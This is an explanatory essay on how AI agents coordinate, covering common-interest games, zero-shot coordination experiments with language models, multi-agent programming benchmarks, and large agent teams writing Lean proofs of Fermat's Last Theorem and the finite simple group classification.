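A philosopher invented Whiff and Poof to want exactly the same outcome. Real people's aims seldom match so completely, but a developer can give several AI agents a single objective. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a number called a reward, and shift towards the actions that have brought the most reward. If every agent receives the same reward, the agents are in a common-interest game.

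Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive their goals as written instructions. Two models may interpret the same instructions differently, so they share an objective less exactly than agents that share one reward. Experimenters can reduce this difference by telling both models that the team will get a single score.

### Learning from a shared reward

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed how agents with one reward can get stuck. In their climbing game, two agents repeatedly choose among three actions, and both receive the number in the table:

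| | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: Y | Agent 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: Y** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: Z** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose each agent tracks the average payoff from each of its own actions, usually picks the action with the highest average, and occasionally tries another. At first both agents choose more or less at random. Agent 1 then averages about −6.3 from X, −5.7 from Y and 1.7 from Z, and agent 2 averages about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so both settle on Z and earn 5. Agent 1 later discovers that Y earns 6 when agent 2 chooses Z, and switches to Y. Agent 2 then discovers that Y now earns 7, and switches too.

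The agents settle on Y, a person-by-person optimum worth 7, although both would earn 11 if they chose X together. An agent that tries X alone gets −30, so X is better than Y only if the partner picks it nearly half the time. Agents that experiment only occasionally choose X far less often than that. Agents that also recorded their partner's choices did little better. Claus and Boutilier got better results from optimistic agents, which give weight to the best reward an action could bring. This optimism favours X here, but it does not help agents choose between two equally good joint actions.

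An agent that can read a game's rules can sometimes work out how to coordinate without trial and error. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game in which Alice can see whether Bob's lever will release a trampoline or a tiger. Alice decides whether to jump, then Bob, who sees only whether she jumped, decides whether to pull the lever. The pair earn a reward if Alice jumps and Bob releases a trampoline. "Never jump, never pull" is an equilibrium, and two widely used learning algorithms usually end up in it. Several language models worked out that Alice should jump only when there is a trampoline, so Bob can safely pull the lever after a jump.

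### Partners who have never met

Developers often train a team by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies can adopt any convention that works for them, and an agent trained separately may have learned a different one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. They get 1 point if they match on any of the first nine, 0.9 if they match on the tenth, and nothing otherwise. Self-play settles on one of the nine by chance, so two agents trained separately match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever because it is the odd one out, much like the people in Amsterdam who chose the 9 among several 10s.

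In zero-shot coordination, agents from separate developers must work together without having practised together or talked beforehand. The developers may agree on a general training method, but not on a solution to the particular game. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable options for one partner during training. For example, in a game where both agents must pull the same lever, lever 3 may be a different lever for the partner. An agent then gains nothing from a habit of pulling lever 3, and learns to pull the lever with the unusual payoff. To use other-play, the developers must know which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

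Even two copies of the same program can block each other. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo driverless cars that hesitated at a narrow passage because each tried to let the other through. Yielding works well with human drivers, who then go first, but two cars that both yield can end up waiting for each other, like two people who meet in a corridor and both follow the rule "if blocked, stay put".

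Agents can also learn conflicting conventions from their training data. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this extra training. Each rule works in its own country. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but even a model that drives better would have to consider that its partner may have learned a different rule.

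### The cat, the dog and the light bulb

Hayler and colleagues examined this last ability most closely in a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees an animal, equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both at no cost, or pay 5 to remove the wall. Either player can also give up. The common payoffs are:

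| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses correctly | 10 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal | 5 |
| Alice gives up at once | 1 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob gives up | 0.5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses wrongly | −10 |

If Alice and Bob both knew that "on" meant cat, they would always get 10, and "on means dog" would work just as well. If they haven't agreed on either meaning, Bob is as likely to read the light wrongly as correctly, so signalling is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 on average if he guesses. Removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5 with any competent partner. If Alice believes with probability *p* that Bob reads the light the same way she does, signalling is worth 20*p* − 10, which exceeds 5 only when *p* is above three quarters.

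Pairs of different language models mostly scored well below 5, although their instructions explained that they would play with independent partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither code was better and then used "on" for a cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, considered it natural for "on" to mean dog. Some other models, when playing Alice, turned the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob learned nothing from it.

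The experimenters also had five models write programs that could play both roles. Each program averaged 9.75 when it played both sides. It averaged 2.41 when paired with another program by the same model, and −0.51 when paired with a program by a different model. Many of the programs put the animals and the light settings in order, then matched the first animal with the first setting. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. Even the alphabetical order of the animals depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

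GPT-5.2 did worse as Alice when it knew that its partner was a copy of itself. It removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. It switched the light on for both cats and dogs, acting as though the two copies had a shared code even though they had none.

More capable models are not consistently better at this game. Hayler and colleagues had three newer models play Alice at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers. They removed the wall this often:

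| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but it lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9, because its reasoning more often led it to assume that its partner would share its convention. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The small model Qwen3-14B removed it more than 95 per cent of the time, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking kept switching on the light.

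### Shared principles instead of shared conventions

Independent developers cannot agree on a code for every game their agents may play, but they could give all their agents the same general advice. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short version of such advice, under which an agent should check before acting whether its plan relies on a signal that it could replace with an equally good one, or on roles that the two players could swap. If so, it should avoid the plan.

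They tried this on nine simple tasks, with two copies of the same model in each team. The table gives the share of games that ended in failure, meaning a score at or below a low limit, such as 0 in Cat and Dog:

| Task | Grok 4.1 Fast | With principles | GPT-5.2 | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
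| The same, with scrambled signals | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| A small card game with one best plan | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| The card game with two equally good plans | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Crossing a bridge that cannot hold both for long | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Changing places in a narrow tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Choosing a row and a column in a payoff table | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
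| Matching on one of five levers, ten rounds | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The principles reduced failures in six tasks for Grok and five for GPT-5.2, but a lower failure rate does not always mean a better result. In the ten-round signalling game, agents who reveal the answer every time earn 5 per round, or 50 in all. Agents who try a signal once and then keep the meaning that the first result supports earn 100 if the first guess is right and 80 if it is wrong. Grok averaged 96 without the principles and exactly 50 with them. The advice against arbitrary conventions also stopped the agents from forming a useful one as they played.

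On the bridge, the principles raised Grok's average score from about −150 to −16, even though the failure rate was higher. Without the principles, the bridge collapsed in seven of Grok's 50 games, which lowered the score by 1,000 each time. With them, it never collapsed, but in 15 games the agents took too long, typically because each was waiting for the other to go first.

The principles helped most clearly in Cat and Dog, with partners from different companies. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 combinations of roles. The pairs averaged 3.3 without the principles, but every pair scored 5 in every game when given them. Examples of good play from other games were much less reliable. For the models that wrote programs, the principles helped only in Cat and Dog and one other game.

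An automated search later found advice about a third as long as the handwritten version. The shorter advice is to prefer actions that would still make sense if the partner interpreted the situation differently, and it improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results more than the handwritten version did. Neither version raised scores in a reduced form of Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints.

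### What stands out to a language model

Without a convention, people often look for an option that stands out. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on the matching questions that Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked the models each of the 28 questions 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

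When told only to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. This is weak evidence that they can coordinate, since similar models can give the same answers without coordinating. When told to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people drew on cultural associations and the models tended to choose centrally placed options.

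More reasoning did not help here either. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help it coordinate with a partner who sees the list in a different order. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above, but prompting them to choose the most noticeable option had little effect.

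A conspicuous label can also draw agents away from a better payoff. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, one lever has a slightly higher payoff than the rest, and a big red arrow marks a different lever. Gemini 3 Pro consistently wrote programs that chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs. Either rule works if both partners follow it, but the two models fail to coordinate when paired with each other. The written principles solved this problem, even though they do not mention payoffs or labels.

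### Two agents on the same code

These games allow little or no communication, whereas agents at work can usually talk. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. They succeeded if their changes could be merged and the result passed the tests for both features.

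Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The gap between pairs and single agents was similarly large for MiniMax-M2. It was narrower for two smaller Qwen models, but they were much weaker alone. All five models date from 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the strongest agents of late 2026 coordinate.

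The single agent also has an advantage in this comparison because it sees both assignments and all the code, while each member of a pair sees only its own assignment and its own copy of the code. Some of the gap could therefore come from divided information, which also hurt the bicycle managers who could not see each other's stock. But pairs that could talk were able to send each other their full instructions, and they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. They still did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not talk.

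The messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. Conflicting edits occurred in 29 per cent of cases when an agent stated a plan in its first turn, and in 52 per cent otherwise. However, two agents can edit separate lines and still write code that does not work together. In one case, the agents agreed exactly who would edit what but never discussed the values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as if that work would not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26 per cent the agents failed to pass on information or answer questions. The agents could not open each other's copies, so they could not check a partner's claim that a change was finished. Successful pairs more often made specific commitments, such as which lines each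 would edit, and both confirmed them.

Larger teams did worse. On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Some decline would be expected if each agent added another feature that had to work. But if the features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, the success rate would have fallen only to about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The additional decline suggests that coordination itself became harder.

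### Skill at the task and skill at teamwork

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, measured the two abilities separately. They placed teams of agents in a survival game with mining, building, trading and fighting. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, while others require one agent to finish what another has started before time runs out. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward.

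On the hardest setting, 13 language models earned an average of about 6 per cent of the reward overall. GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 per cent of the reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2 per cent of the reward for coordinated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 and 17.5 per cent respectively, and its score on coordinated tasks was level with that of agents trained in the game for a billion steps. Three of the researchers played a single session as a team and earned 22 per cent of the total reward in 455 of a possible 10,000 steps, which shows that higher scores were possible.

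In the game, communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. This differs from the programming result, perhaps because agents in the game can see what their teammates are doing and respond. Teams of different models did better than teams of one model on ordinary tasks, but worse on coordinated tasks.

### How large teams have succeeded

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, making a defined request and getting a defined result. They have trouble when they must deal with one another as lasting peers with no clear hierarchy. This difference helps explain why some teams do much better than others.

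The largest successful teams of 2026 had both a hierarchy and defined results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours using Lean, a language that lets software verify a proof line by line. A smaller team had completed the first such proof in September, but its early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. That team recovered by moving to a platform that showed how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to work on.

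The larger team had only general-purpose tools. Its work was organised like this:

1. The experimenters supplied 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it.
2. They made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers. The lead divided up the problem and assigned the parts.
3. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.
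4. Each agent wrote its proofs in a separate workspace, checked them with Lean and submitted them to a common collection, where a grader checked them again.

A shared database also lets identical agents divide tasks without relying on chance. If two helpers try to claim the same task at once, the database can accept one claim and reject the other. The hierarchy alone does not explain the larger team's speed. The September team took 11 days, but the larger team had a newer model and started with 47 results that the September team had already proved.

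Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports an even bigger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which originally filled about 15,000 pages. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the plan the agents received at the start, which had 108 milestones. Lean again checked every logical step.

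Mathematical proof suits this way of working unusually well. Once the team has settled on a statement to prove, any valid proof will do, so an agent can use another's result without knowing the proof. Lean checks each proof, so the agents don't have to trust each other's claims that the work is done. The programming pairs had no such check on each other's work, and had to decide for themselves how their two pieces would fit together.
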